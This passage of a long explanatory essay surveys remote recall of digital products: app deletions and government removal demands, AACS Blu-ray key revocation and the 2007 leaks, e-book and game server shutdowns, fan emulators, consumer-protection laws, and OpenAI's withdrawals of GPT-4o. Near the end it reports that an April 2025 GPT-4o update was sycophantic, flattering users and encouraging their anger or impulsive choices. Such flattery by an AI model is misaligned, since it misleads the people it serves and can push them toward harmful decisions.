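The new rules could help against malware, because criminals would find it harder to return under a new name after Google caught them. But they could be a serious problem for developers who need anonymity, such as the administrator of Eyes Up, an app that collects videos of ICE activity. He asked to be identified only as Mark in 404 Media's *Apple banned an app that simply archived videos of ICE abuses* because he feared retaliation. A developer in his position would have to give Google his real name or ask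 his users to click through the warnings.

### Security and censorship

The DroidDream attack is a strong argument for letting a company delete apps remotely. Its victims could not see the hidden app, and many would never have read a warning or followed instructions for removing it. Some commenters on Cannings's post wanted Google to ask first or let people opt out. Asking would have left the malware on the phones of everyone who ignored the message, and infected phones can also be used to attack other people.

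Another commenter on the same post was thinking of Egypt, whose government had shut down the internet and mobile services during the protests earlier that year, which also damaged the economy. The commenter feared that a more sophisticated government could get Google to remove only the apps that helped its opponents, and predicted that Google would comply if a Western power asked. Removing selected apps would avoid most of the economic damage of a general shutdown, so a government may be more willing to do it.

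Governments already make many such requests to app stores. Apple said in its report for 2024, cited in the *Amended Complaint*, that it had removed more than 1,700 apps from its store at the request of foreign governments. Tsai recalls that Apple also gave in to American senators in 2011 and banned apps that showed drunk-driving checkpoints, after first defending the apps as good for public safety.

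US officials objected to ICEBlock on security grounds. Bondi said it put agents at risk, and the FBI's director said that a gunman who attacked an ICE facility in Dallas in September 2025 had searched for apps of this kind. Officials had not said whether he used one, according to *ICEBlock creator devastated by Google, Apple decision to remove app* (Grantham-Philips, O'Brien and Chan, 2025). Aaron replied that nobody needs an app to know there are ICE agents at an ICE facility. *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (AppleInsider, 2026) reported in September that Apple still described the removal as necessary for safety.

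This argument is much weaker for Eyes Up, which Apple removed a day after ICEBlock, because the app did not track agents in real time, according to Mark. Its owner sued together with the creator of a Facebook group about ICE sightings in Chicago. In April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removals and hinting at prosecution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. He called the officials' social media posts "thinly veiled threats", as quoted in Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers*.

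The government settled in November. It agreed to stop pressuring Apple and Facebook's owner, Meta, and the judge's injunction became permanent, according to *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (The Indianapolis Focal, 2026). Aaron's own lawsuit is in a different court, where he must show that Bondi coerced Apple rather than just persuaded it. The Justice Department says he has offered only conclusory allegations about what she told the company, MediaPost's *Trump Admin Battles ICEBlock Creator Over App Store Ouster* reported.

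The defendants in both cases are government officials. A ruling against them can stop them from threatening Apple, but Apple, as a private company, remains free to keep an app out of its store. Bondi publicly demanded only that Apple remove the app from its store, not that it delete the app from phones. If an official asked Apple to delete an app from a million phones, the main obstacles would be the law and Apple's willingness to refuse.

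## Revoking the keys of Blu-ray and HD DVD players

Amazon, Google and Apple disabled things on devices that connected to their servers. A disc player may never connect to anything, so nobody can send it a command. For the high-definition discs that went on sale in 2006, film studios and electronics companies adopted a system that delivers revocations on the discs. A revoked player still plays its owner's existing discs but cannot play discs made after the revocation.

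The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects Blu-ray discs, and it also protected HD DVD, a rival format that failed in 2008. A licensing body called AACS LA issues the keys and decides which ones to revoke. CSS, the older encryption system on ordinary DVDs, had a similar revocation feature, but nobody could use it. *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), explained that CSS had only a few distinct player identities. Many players shared each identity, so revoking one would have broken every player that used it.

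### From the player's keys to the film

AACS LA's technical specification, *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), describes how a player uses its keys to decrypt a film. Every player leaves the factory with a set of secret device keys, each 16 bytes long. Every disc carries a Media Key Block, a list of entries that all contain the same secret number, the media key, each encrypted with a different key. A valid player can work out the key to one entry and decrypt it to get the media key. It then uses the media key and other data on the disc to obtain the title key, which decrypts the film.

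AACS LA revokes a player by issuing a new block in which that player cannot open any entry. Factories put the new block on the discs they press from then on, and the player's owner finds out by inserting one of these discs. Under the specification, the manufacturer decides what the player does next. One suggested option is to display a code for a service technician.

Revocation does not change discs that people already own. The blocks on those discs still contain an entry that the revoked player can open, so someone who never buys or rents another disc will never notice the revocation.

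### Shutting out a thousand players among two billion

AACS identifies each player by a 31-digit binary number, which allows for about 2.1 billion players. The simplest block would hold one entry for each valid player. At 16 bytes an entry, the block would take up 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc can store. At the other extreme, AACS LA could create a separate key for every possible group of players, so that each disc would need only one entry. But each player would have to store a key for every group that included it, and the number of those groups has hundreds of millions of digits.

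AACS uses a method between these extremes, which Naor, Naor and Lotspiech presented in 2001 in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*. Their field, broadcast encryption, studies how to send one message to a large audience so that only some of them can read it. They were especially interested in "stateless" receivers, which cannot keep a record of past messages. A stateless disc player has only the keys it was built with and the disc in its tray. It may have missed every earlier revocation, so each new disc has to include all of them.

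The method arranges the players as the ends of a tree. With eight players, for example, the tree divides them into 1–4 and 5–8, then into pairs, then into single players. Each entry on the disc serves all the players on one branch except those on a smaller branch inside it.

- Revoking player 3 takes one entry, for everyone except 3.
- Revoking 3 and 4 also takes one, for everyone except that pair.
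- Revoking 3 and 6 takes two: one for 1–4 except 3, and one for 5–8 except 6.
- Revoking 1 and 3 takes three: one for the pair 1–2 except 1, one for the pair 3–4 except 3, and one for everyone except 1–4.

The entry for "everyone except 3" needs a key that seven players know and player 3 does not. In the full system each player belongs to billions of such groups, too many to store a key for each. So a player stores a few keys and calculates the others. A one-way function turns the key for one point in the tree into keys for the two points below it, and nobody can feasibly run the function backwards. Each player receives keys for the branches next to its own path down the tree, but never for a point on the path itself.

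Player 3 stores keys for three branches (5–8, 1–2 and 4) to use with entries that serve the whole tree except one branch. From these it can calculate the "everyone except" key for any player but itself. It also needs two keys for entries that serve only players 1–4, one for entries that serve only players 3 and 4, and one for discs that revoke nobody, for a total of seven.

With N players, of which r are revoked, the general formulas are:

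- keys stored in each player = ½(log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1
- entries on each disc ≤ 2r − 1

Here log₂ N is the number of times the tree divides. With eight players it is 3, and the first formula gives 4.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 7. With 2³¹ players it is 31, so each player stores 497 keys, which take up just under 8 kilobytes. AACS players may need only 253 keys each, according to a commenter on CITP's *AACS* (2007), part of a series of posts by the Princeton computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman. The commenter reported that AACS reduces the number by dividing the tree into 512 smaller ones.

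If AACS LA revokes 1,000 players, the block needs at most 1,999 entries, which take up about 32 kilobytes at 16 bytes each. Each entry also needs a 5-byte label showing which players it serves, which raises the maximum to about 42 kilobytes. This worst case is unlikely. AACS LA gives an average of 1.28 entries per revoked player, so 1,000 players would need about 27 kilobytes with the labels included, or roughly a millionth of a 25-gigabyte disc.

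Naor and colleagues also described a simpler method, in which each entry can cover only a complete branch with no revoked players. Revoking player 3 would take three entries, for player 4, players 1–2 and players 5–8. The following table compares the methods, without labels, for 2³¹ players with 1,000 revoked.

| Method | Keys stored per player | Most entries per disc | Size of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
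| One entry per valid player | 1 | 2.1 billion | 34 GB |
| Complete branches only | about 31 | about 21,000 | 337 kB |
| Branches with a part left out (AACS) | 497 | 1,999 | 32 kB |

The owners of the 1,000 revoked players would gain nothing by pooling their keys, because Naor and colleagues designed the method to withstand this. There is also plenty of room for more revocations, since a million would need at most 32 megabytes.

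### The leaks and updates of 2007

Hackers could take keys from the players instead of breaking this scheme. PC programs such as Corel's WinDVD and CyberLink's PowerDVD could play the discs, and they had to keep their keys on computers that their users controlled. Felten wrote for CITP that every player has to recover a film's title key to show the film, so a skilled engineer who works hard enough will find it. He expected this to be easier with programs than with dedicated players.

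In January 2007, Felten reported on Freedom to Tinker, the center's blog, that websites claimed to have title keys for about fifty HD DVD films, around a third of those available on Amazon. A title key opens only one film, but in February hackers published a "processing key" that opened most of the discs on sale. A player calculates this kind of key to open its entry in the block. AACS LA had not revoked any players yet, so many discs used the same entries, and the same key worked on all of them.

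On April 6, AACS LA announced that it had acted with manufacturers to "expire the encryption keys" of certain PC programs. Users of those programs would have to download an update with new keys. By then hackers had unlocked more than 100 films on HD DVD and more than 50 on Blu-ray, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2*.

AACS LA could have revoked the old keys without an update, but that would have stopped law-abiding customers from playing new discs. In CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), Felten wrote that the update took months because the software companies had to reorganize their programs. Issuing new keys is quick, but if nothing else had changed, hackers could have found them at once by repeating their earlier work. One commenter disagreed and blamed slow coordination among studios, software makers and disc factories. The license agreement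 also entitled player manufacturers to ninety days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys. Studios reportedly postponed some films to wait for the new software.

The first discs to revoke the old keys were due in late May, about seven weeks after the announcement, though the Los Angeles Times had told WinDVD users that they had about three months to install the update. If someone put one of these discs into a PC without updating the software, the old version of WinDVD would no longer play any high-definition Hollywood film on that computer, including discs the user had owned for months.

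The specification suggests why. On a PC, the drive and the program are separate products, and each checks that the other is still valid. A drive keeps the newest list of revoked programs it has found on any disc, and won't work with a program on that list. One new disc can therefore stop a program from playing any disc in the collection until the user updates the program. The old discs are unaffected and would still play in a dedicated player. Commenters on Felten's post reported that hackers had altered one model of drive so that it no longer enforced the list. An ordinary user who had missed the update would not have known how to do that.

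Customers who got the new discs a few days before they were officially on sale confirmed that the leaked keys did not work on them. But CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* reported that SlySoft, a company in Antigua, had already updated its copying program AnyDVD to open them. SlySoft had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA revoked the others. The revocation had taken three months from the first leak of a player's keys. AACS LA could examine AnyDVD to find out which player SlySoft had used, but would then have to give ninety days' notice again.

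### Trying to suppress a number

New blocks could make the leaked processing key useless for future discs, but the key would always open the old ones, so AACS LA also tried to get it off the internet. The key was 16 bytes long, usually written as 32 letters and digits. AACS LA sent letters to Google and others in mid-April, according to *The key to Wikipedia* (2007), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost.

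One letter went to Digg, a site where users recommended web pages and voted on them. After consulting its lawyers, Digg began deleting posts that linked to the key. On May 1 users responded by submitting such links faster than staff could remove them, and for a while the links filled the whole front page. That night Digg gave up, and its founder, Kevin Rose, posted the key himself, as Felten reported in CITP's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key*.

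By then people were spreading the key in ways that had little to do with copying films. *The New York Times*, quoted in *The most famous number on the Internet* (2007), described a 24-year-old musician who sang it to an improvised tune on YouTube, where the song was played more than 45,000 times. Some commenters on Felten's post thought that Digg's users were angrier about the deletion of posts discussing the censorship than about the key. One rewrote the key as a decimal number and asked whether that was illegal too. Another pointed out that people had put the key into web addresses, so AACS LA could not demand the removal of those pages without repeating the key in its own letters.

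A site could keep the key off its own pages if it wanted to, as Wikipedia did by filtering it out of articles. But AACS LA needed every site to cooperate, and the key was short enough to copy onto a piece of paper. The key also kept working on old discs, unlike a stolen password, which becomes useless once its owner changes it.

### Hidden attackers and honest owners

SlySoft sold a program that AACS LA could buy and examine. Other attackers could be harder to identify, and AACS LA cannot revoke a player's keys until it knows which player leaked them. Published device keys show which player that was, but an attacker can reveal much less by keeping them private and publishing only title keys.

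In CITP's series, Halderman discussed one such attacker, who runs a website where visitors upload the block from a disc and receive the title key. AACS LA could trace the player behind the site by uploading a fake block that only half of all players can open. Whether the site returns a key shows which half the player is in. Each further test halves the number of suspects, so 31 tests could single out one player among 2.1 billion. But the attacker can refuse requests from strangers. Commenters also suggested that the site answer only when the list of revoked players matched the list on a real disc, which would make a fake block easy to spot.

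A studio can also trace pirated copies of the film itself. It puts several slightly different versions of a few short scenes on the disc, so that different players show different versions. If each scene has eight versions, one scene in a pirated copy rules out about seven-eighths of the players. Eleven scenes could in principle distinguish all 2.1 billion players. As of January 2007, Felten and Halderman had not yet seen a disc that used this method, and they expected that attackers could confuse the results by combining keys from several players.

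Even if AACS LA identifies the player, revoking it may do more harm than good, as Halderman explained in another CITP post. Suppose an attacker has one player's device keys and posts title keys for a few films each week. If AACS LA revokes the player, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep its device keys secret. He can publish them, and then anyone can decrypt all the older discs. If AACS LA leaves the player alone, most of those discs stay protected. AACS LA must therefore weigh protecting new releases against losing protection on old ones. An attacker can exploit this by publishing few enough title keys that revoking the player isn't worthwhile.

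This example assumes that revocation affects only the attacker. AACS allows manufacturers to give every player its own set of keys, so that AACS LA can disable one machine and not others of the same model. But it also allows several players to share a set, as copies of programs such as WinDVD did. Revoking the shared keys affected everyone who used that version, much as all of Facebook's internal apps stopped working when Apple revoked its certificate. The Los Angeles Times called the process "a blunt instrument" because it did not distinguish people who had shared pirated films from people who had only watched their own.

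EFF added that pirated copies from file-sharing networks contain no list of revoked players. Only people who paid for their films risked losing access through no fault of their own, which gave them another reason to prefer pirated copies.

Giving each machine its own keys may not solve the problem either. A commenter on CITP's May post pointed out that if a flaw lets hackers take the keys from one player, they can use the same flaw on another of the same model. Revoking the machines one by one would then be useless, and AACS LA would have to disable the whole model or get the manufacturer to fix the flaw, which may be difficult if the players aren't online. Halderman thought making large numbers of customers throw away expensive players would be a business disaster.

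### Felten's model of the contest

In CITP's series in January 2007, Felten tried to predict how much AACS would be worth to the studios if both sides played as well as possible. He measured this by how much more revenue a studio would earn from a disc if AACS were unbreakable than if it had no effect. The result depends on two quantities.

C is the average time hackers need to break into another player. L is the commercial lifetime of a disc, defined as the time it takes for the value of protecting the disc to fall to about 37% of its level on release day. That value declines exponentially from release, and a disc earns about 63% of its total protected value during time L.

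The rules are simple. Hackers can use a compromised player to open any discs already on sale, but once they do, AACS LA can revoke it and protect all later discs. According to Felten, the hackers' best strategy is to wait for some time after each revocation while new discs accumulate, then open them all at once. The studios keep roughly this share of the value:

C / (C + L)

Felten had no good data, but guessed that C would be measured in weeks and L in months. Suppose C is three weeks and L is three months, or 13 weeks. The studios then keep 3 / (3 + 13), or about 19%. If protection would have added $1 million to a film's revenue, they get about $190,000 of it. If breaking into another player took six months instead of three weeks, they would keep two-thirds.

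The estimate of L matters just as much. One commenter observed that none of the ten best-selling DVDs had been on the sales chart for more than five weeks, and suggested L might be only two or three weeks. If C and L were both three weeks, the studios would keep half the value. Another commenter thought a disc kept selling much longer, perhaps until the film appeared on television.

A commenter raised a more basic objection. Under the formula, protection is worth nothing when C is zero, but studios kept using CSS on DVDs for years after hackers had broken it. The commenter argued that copying was still too much trouble for most people, and that studios could keep it that way by suing anyone who made it easy. The model leaves out this benefit, so it probably makes the studios' position look worse than it was.

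The model also leaves out a delay that helps the hackers. It assumes that AACS LA can protect new discs as soon as it learns of a compromised player, but in 2007 this took about three months, and every disc pressed in the meantime could still be decrypted. A shorter notice period would have reduced the delay, but CITP estimated that producing and shipping discs with a new block would still take at least several weeks.

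The delay also gives hackers time to prepare. If they can break into a player every three weeks, they may have four more ready by the time AACS LA has revoked the first. SlySoft did have a compromised player in reserve, although Felten had told a commenter that hackers following the best strategy in his model would rarely do this. The long delay makes holding players in reserve much more attractive.

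A message to a cryptography mailing list, *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, argued that an occasional leaked key does a satellite television company little harm. The company stays in contact with its customers' receivers and can replace their keys, and a key that stopped working last week will not open the program a viewer wants to watch tonight. Someone who buys a disc player, by contrast, may have no further contact with the company that made it. Each leaked key opens every disc already sold or waiting in a warehouse, so even one leak every couple of months could do great damage.

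### How video companies revoke access now

Blu-ray discs still rely on the same basic scheme. AACS LA's 2019 edition of the specification makes no technical changes to the one from July 2011. It describes a newer class of players that use one block for both revocation and tracing. When such a player opens its entry in the block, it also gets a number from 0 to 1,023, which determines which versions of certain scenes it can show. AACS LA expects this to be better at identifying leaks over the long term, and says it can respond to an effectively unlimited number of attacks.

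Some players also receive new keys routinely, whether or not anyone has stolen the old ones, which the specification calls "proactive renewal". A player without the latest update may be unable to play a new disc, as if it had been revoked, until the user installs the update. Under the specification, manufacturers should make this process as seamless as possible. Stolen keys eventually stop working on new discs even if AACS LA never discovers the theft, but owners have to keep their players up to date.

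Streaming services can revoke access much faster because their players normally need a key from a license server, which can refuse it even for a film that came out years ago. A developer could use either design for encrypted model weights on a customer's machine, refusing keys only for new versions or requiring permission each time the existing version starts. The second gives the developer much more control, but the customer then depends on the license server to run weights already on their own machine.

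## Books and games that stopped working when license servers closed

Some license servers stop granting access only because their operator has lost interest in the business. Microsoft closed its e-book store in 2019, and the French publisher Ubisoft closed its racing game *The Crew* in 2024. All buyers lost their purchases in both cases, but fans later got *The Crew* running again without Ubisoft's help.

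### Microsoft's e-book store

Microsoft added books to its online store in 2017, but they never became widely popular, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft ebooks are going away, but buyers will get refunds*. Customers read them in Edge, Microsoft's web browser. Microsoft stopped selling books on April 2, 2019, and warned customers in *The books category is closing* that books they already had would stop opening in early July. Windows Central's *Reminder* noted that Microsoft never gave an exact day.

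The Register (2019) reported that Microsoft would turn off the servers that checked whether a customer had bought a book, and that Edge would not display a book it could not check. Microsoft also planned to remove the books from Edge. The Next Web (2019) reported that free books had the same DRM as paid ones, so they would stop working at the same time. Customers who had rented a book could keep it until the rental period ended.

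Microsoft automatically refunded buyers the full purchase price. It also gave a $25 credit to anyone who had made notes in a book before April 2, however many notes they had made. Amazon had offered Kindle owners their notes back along with the Orwell books, but Microsoft offered only money.

Unlike Amazon, Microsoft gave its customers three months' warning, plenty of time for a skilled reader to try to remove the DRM. But as with the Orwell books, few people had much reason to try.

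### The closure of *The Crew*

Ubisoft released *The Crew* in 2014. The Autopian reported that the game needed a constant connection to Ubisoft's servers, even for someone who owned the disc and always played alone. By about 2020 it had attracted more than 12 million players, according to DSOGaming. According to a group of fans quoted in Drifted's *The Crew Is Making A Comeback, But Not How You Might Expect*, Ubisoft withdrew the game from sale without warning on December 14, 2023, and announced a few hours later that it would close the servers on March 31, 2024. When the servers closed, the single-player campaign stopped working too.

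In April, players began to find that Ubisoft had also removed the game's license from their accounts on Ubisoft Connect, its PC game store and launcher. The game was already unplayable, but the removal made it harder to download the files needed to revive it. People who had bought the game on Steam, another company's store, could still download it.

Two players, Matthew Cassell and Alan Liu, sued Ubisoft over *The Crew* in November 2024. According to Twogpedia's *Ubisoft X The Crew Lawsuit Continues*, they had bought the game in 2018 and 2020 and argued that Ubisoft had led them to believe they were buying the game itself, not a limited license. Ubisoft answered that they had no reason to think so and that the packaging mentioned a notice period before any closure, as PCGamesInsider.biz's *Ubisoft lawyers say players never owned The Crew* reported. A third plaintiff, Angel Cerrato, argued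 that closing the servers had made Crew Credits, an in-game currency that players bought with real money, expire in violation of the federal law that also limits expiry dates on gift cards.

The parties agreed to settle, and Ubisoft admitted no fault. Ubisoft would put $2 million into a fund for people in the United States who had bought the game or anything in it, according to the Sacramento County Superior Court's notice to buyers, *Cassell, et al. v. Ubisoft, Inc*. Those who filed a claim by June 11, 2026 could choose $7 in cash or $15 to spend in Ubisoft's store. The fund would cover about 286,000 cash payments. The settlement would not make the game playable again. The court scheduled its final approval hearing for November 13, 2026.

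A French consumer group, Que Choisir, has sued Ubisoft separately in Créteil, near Paris. It argues that Ubisoft should have told buyers, before the sale, when the game would stop working, according to Tech4Gamers' *Ubisoft Hit With Fresh Lawsuit Over The Crew Server Shutdown*. Que Choisir wants a ruling on what buyers of a game own, a question the American settlement leaves open.

### What a replacement server has to supply

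Closing a server may disable every copy of a work on the same day, but how long the copies stay disabled depends on what the server supplied.

In the simplest case, the whole game is on the player's machine and the server only confirms that the player has paid. A programmer can write a small replacement server that always confirms and point the game at it, or alter the game to skip the check.

Encryption makes this harder, because the replacement also has to supply the right key. Nobody can work out a well-chosen key from the encrypted file, so someone must have copied the key from a working machine before the server closed. If every customer's copy uses the same key, one person who saved it can help all the others.

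If part of the game runs only on the server, such as the code that controls opponents or tracks what each player has earned, the replacement has to include that part too. Outsiders have never had the server program, so they can only study the messages it exchanged with the game and write a new program that behaves the same way.

One product can combine these designs. 2K plans to close the servers for its basketball game *NBA 2K25* on December 31, 2026, a little over two years after releasing it at $70. *Congress Just Declared War on Digital-Only Gaming* (Aurum, 2026) reports that several modes will keep working offline, but the two most popular will stop because they depend on a virtual currency that exists only on 2K's servers.

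*The Crew* also relied on its servers for more than permission to run. One of the fans who revived it told Eurogamer, in an interview reported by Insider Gaming, that they began work as soon as Ubisoft announced the closure in December 2023. They released *The Crew Unlimited* on September 15, 2025, 21 months after they started and more than 17 months after the servers closed. RacingGames' "Modders Appear To Have Saved The Crew 1" had reported a working offline mode before the release.

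Players already had the game's files on their computers, but the game needed replies from Ubisoft's servers. The team wrote a "server emulator", a program that sends those replies instead. A player can run the emulator on the same PC as the game and save progress there, or connect to a public server to race other people.

The announcement probably helped the team because it gave them more than three months with the original servers still running. Programmers can use that time to record the messages between a game and its server. If Ubisoft had closed the servers without warning, the team would have had to work out the server's correct replies mainly from the game's own code.

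According to Particle.news' *Fan Emulator Revives The Crew With Offline and Online Play*, players must supply their own PC installation, so people who have the game only on a PlayStation or Xbox disc cannot use the emulator. New players cannot buy the game. The project's leader refused to help people fix problems with pirated copies, but the team had acknowledged that it could not reliably tell who owned the game. Ubisoft could ask a court to stop the team from distributing the emulator, but it has no technical way to switch off a server on a player's own computer.

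Rebuilding a server can take much longer when it runs more of the game. In *EverQuest*, an online role-playing game from 1999, the server controls the monsters, quests and rewards. Volunteers have worked on EQEmulator, a replacement for that server, for more than two decades and have recorded over 12,000 changes to its code. People could play on it long before now, so a basic version takes less work than those figures suggest, but they give some idea of how much there was to rebuild.

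Outsiders would need a new model to replace the server behind a hosted AI model. Leased weights that run on a customer's machine are more like the single-player game. If the developer left them unencrypted, the customer could remove the license check and keep using them.

### California's rule on the word "buy"

California's AB 2426 took effect on January 1, 2025. Under *Section 17500.6* of the California Business and Professions Code (2024), a company that sells revocable access to a digital game, book, film or song may invite customers to "buy" or "purchase" it only if the company meets one of two conditions. It can get each buyer to acknowledge that they are receiving a license, that the license has restrictions, and that the seller may revoke access if it loses its own rights to the work. Or it can say clearly before the sale that "buying" means getting a license, and link to the terms.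 Either notice must be separate from the other terms that the buyer accepts.

The law exempts subscriptions, free goods, and goods that the seller cannot revoke, such as a file that the buyer can download permanently and use offline. A seller can therefore use the word "buy" freely if it gives up the ability to revoke what it sells. Microsoft would have had to warn customers about the books it sold, but not about the free ones.

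Sellers who break the rule may face civil penalties or a misdemeanor charge, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Becomes First State to Pass Law Targeting Advertising* (2024). *Selling Digital Goods in California* (Collins, 2026) reported that by March 2026 law firms had begun bringing class actions under the rule, including one against the game retailer GameStop. But a company that gives the required notice can still switch off everything it has sold.

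### Stop Killing Games

The closure of *The Crew* also prompted the Stop Killing Games campaign, which wants publishers to leave games playable when they end support. The campaign used the European citizens' initiative, a procedure that requires the European Commission to respond to a proposal with at least a million signatures. It collected 1,294,188 valid signatures and reached the minimum number required in 24 countries, according to the European Commission's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026).

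On June 16, 2026, the European Commission refused to propose a law requiring games to be kept playable. It wrote in *On the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026) that such a legal duty "would not be proportionate". It promised to begin talks by the end of the year on a voluntary industry code, which might include clearer labels and standards for closing games.

The Commission also argued that existing EU law already protects buyers. If someone pays in advance for five years of a game and the publisher ends it after four, the publisher owes a refund for the fifth. Most games have no stated period, so the refund depends on how long the buyer could reasonably have expected the game to last. The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on how to decide this. Consumer groups told the Commission that players mostly want to keep their games rather than get refunds.

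The campaign then turned to the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, hoping to add its demands by amendment, according to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026). The Commission published its proposal on November 11. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) describes rules on loot boxes (paid items with random contents), virtual currencies and paid advantages for players. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on a final text.

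Legislators in the United States have not imposed such a duty either. California's AB 1921 would have required publishers to give 60 days' notice before closing a game, and then to provide an offline version, a patch or a full refund. The state Assembly passed it 43 to 16. It failed in a Senate committee at the end of June (Holt, 2026, *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote*). Four senators voted for it and three against, but the others abstained, leaving it short of the majority it needed, according to the Chinese gaming site 3DM (*曝“停止扼杀游戏”法案彻底失败！资本的大手发力施压*, 2026). On October 15, Representative Ritchie Torres of New York announced a federal bill that would require an offline mode before servers close, treat a paid game as a purchase and let the buyer resell it.

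### The publishers' objections

European publishers told the Commission that they might have to redesign games extensively to make them work without servers. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents large American publishers, argued that small studios might be unable to bear the cost and that prices would rise, according to 3DM's *停止扼杀游戏”法案引争议！欧美游戏业界集体反对* (2026). This objection is serious for a game like *EverQuest* but, as consumer groups pointed out, much weaker for a single-player game that contacts a server only to check who is playing. The campaign wants the duty to apply only to games that publishers have yet to develop, so they could plan for it from the start.

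Publishers also license music, cars and actors' likenesses for limited periods, and say they might have to keep renewing those licenses or remove the material. But 2K was due to stop selling *NBA 2K25* on October 30 while leaving several modes working, with real teams and players in them. Evidently, people can sometimes keep using copies they already have after a license expires, though some contracts may be stricter.

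The industry also warns that players could be less safe once a publisher stops fixing security flaws, and that badly moderated private servers could damage a game's reputation. Both risks are real for public servers but much smaller for someone playing alone offline. The Commission added that publishers might have to reveal trade secrets. Releasing the server software could reveal them, though an offline patch might reveal much less.

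### How such a duty would limit recall

A publisher can recall a game only while the game depends on it, and a duty to keep games playable would limit that dependence. The citizens' initiative would stop a publisher from remotely disabling a game until it had given players a reasonable way to run the game without the publisher's involvement. After that, the publisher would have no technical way to recall it. AB 1921 was less strict because it would have let a publisher disable a game and pay refunds, much as Microsoft did with its books.

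This matters little for a racing game that has stopped making money, but if a company wanted to shut down a product because it turned out to be dangerous, the same duty could force the company to give users a copy it could never switch off.

None of these proposals covers AI models. Aurum reports that Torres hopes his bill will set a precedent for other products. If lawmakers applied the same duty to leased model weights, they would need an exception for safety recalls and would have to decide who could invoke it. Amazon's Kindle settlement had an exception for harmful code, but in practice left that decision to Amazon.

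## OpenAI's withdrawals of GPT-4o

After Ubisoft closed the servers for *The Crew*, fans could still work with the game files that players had. Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, have no model files because the models are hosted.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI withdrew an update to it in April 2025, removed it from ChatGPT that August, and removed it again in February 2026. OpenAI made these decisions itself, whereas Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June 2026 because of a US order.

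### How OpenAI switches models

ChatGPT sends each message to OpenAI's servers, which route it to machines running a particular set of weights. "GPT-4o" is a name in a menu, and OpenAI decides which weights the name refers to. By May 2025, the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name.

OpenAI withdraws a model by sending users' requests to other weights. It doesn't need to change anything on the user's phone or computer, and the user has no copy to hand back or hide. Earlier conversations are stored as text, so a different model can continue them.

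Other companies' programs use OpenAI's models through its application programming interface (API). OpenAI also offers "snapshots" there, dated versions that stay the same until it shuts them down. It can therefore remove a model from ChatGPT and still offer it through the API, or do the reverse.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and could also encourage their doubts, anger or impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company monitored the model's use over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong.

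Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

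OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw a version of GPT-4o once it had decided to act, and users could not keep that version running by staying offline. By comparison, Google took four days to begin deleting the DroidDream apps from phones, and AACS LA took three months to revoke its leaked keys.

OpenAI took longer to notice the problem than to fix it. Before the launch, the update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. User ratings will not reveal a fault that users like, and being able to roll back a model quickly does not help until someone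 else notices the fault.

Nobody had used the update for more than a few days, so few people could have come to depend on it. People had used GPT-4o itself for longer, so more of them could have come to depend on it.

### The removal that lasted a day

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. According to company release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), old conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI gave no notice period, and accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5.

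OpenAI wanted to spare users a confusing menu of models. Many had never changed the default, so they had never tried anything better than GPT-4o. But some of ChatGPT's about 700 million weekly users had good reasons for staying with GPT-4o. One Reddit user, quoted by Willison, relied on it for creative collaboration and role-play and found GPT-5 different enough to interfere with their work.

Around noon Pacific time the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month. By August 12 it was back in the menu for all paying users, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported, but free users did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

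*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from August 6 to 14 that used the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% described practical dependence on GPT-4o, often for work. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business said that losing it without warning was a huge blow. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion. Some users had named it, and one wrote that "Rui" could not exist without GPT-4o. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all taking part in a campaign, so these percentages don't measure how common dependence or attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

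The way OpenAI removed the model may have made the protest worse. Lai found that about half of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" also appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Only 31 posts used such words, so this is weak evidence.

Altman seems not to have expected the reaction. He wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

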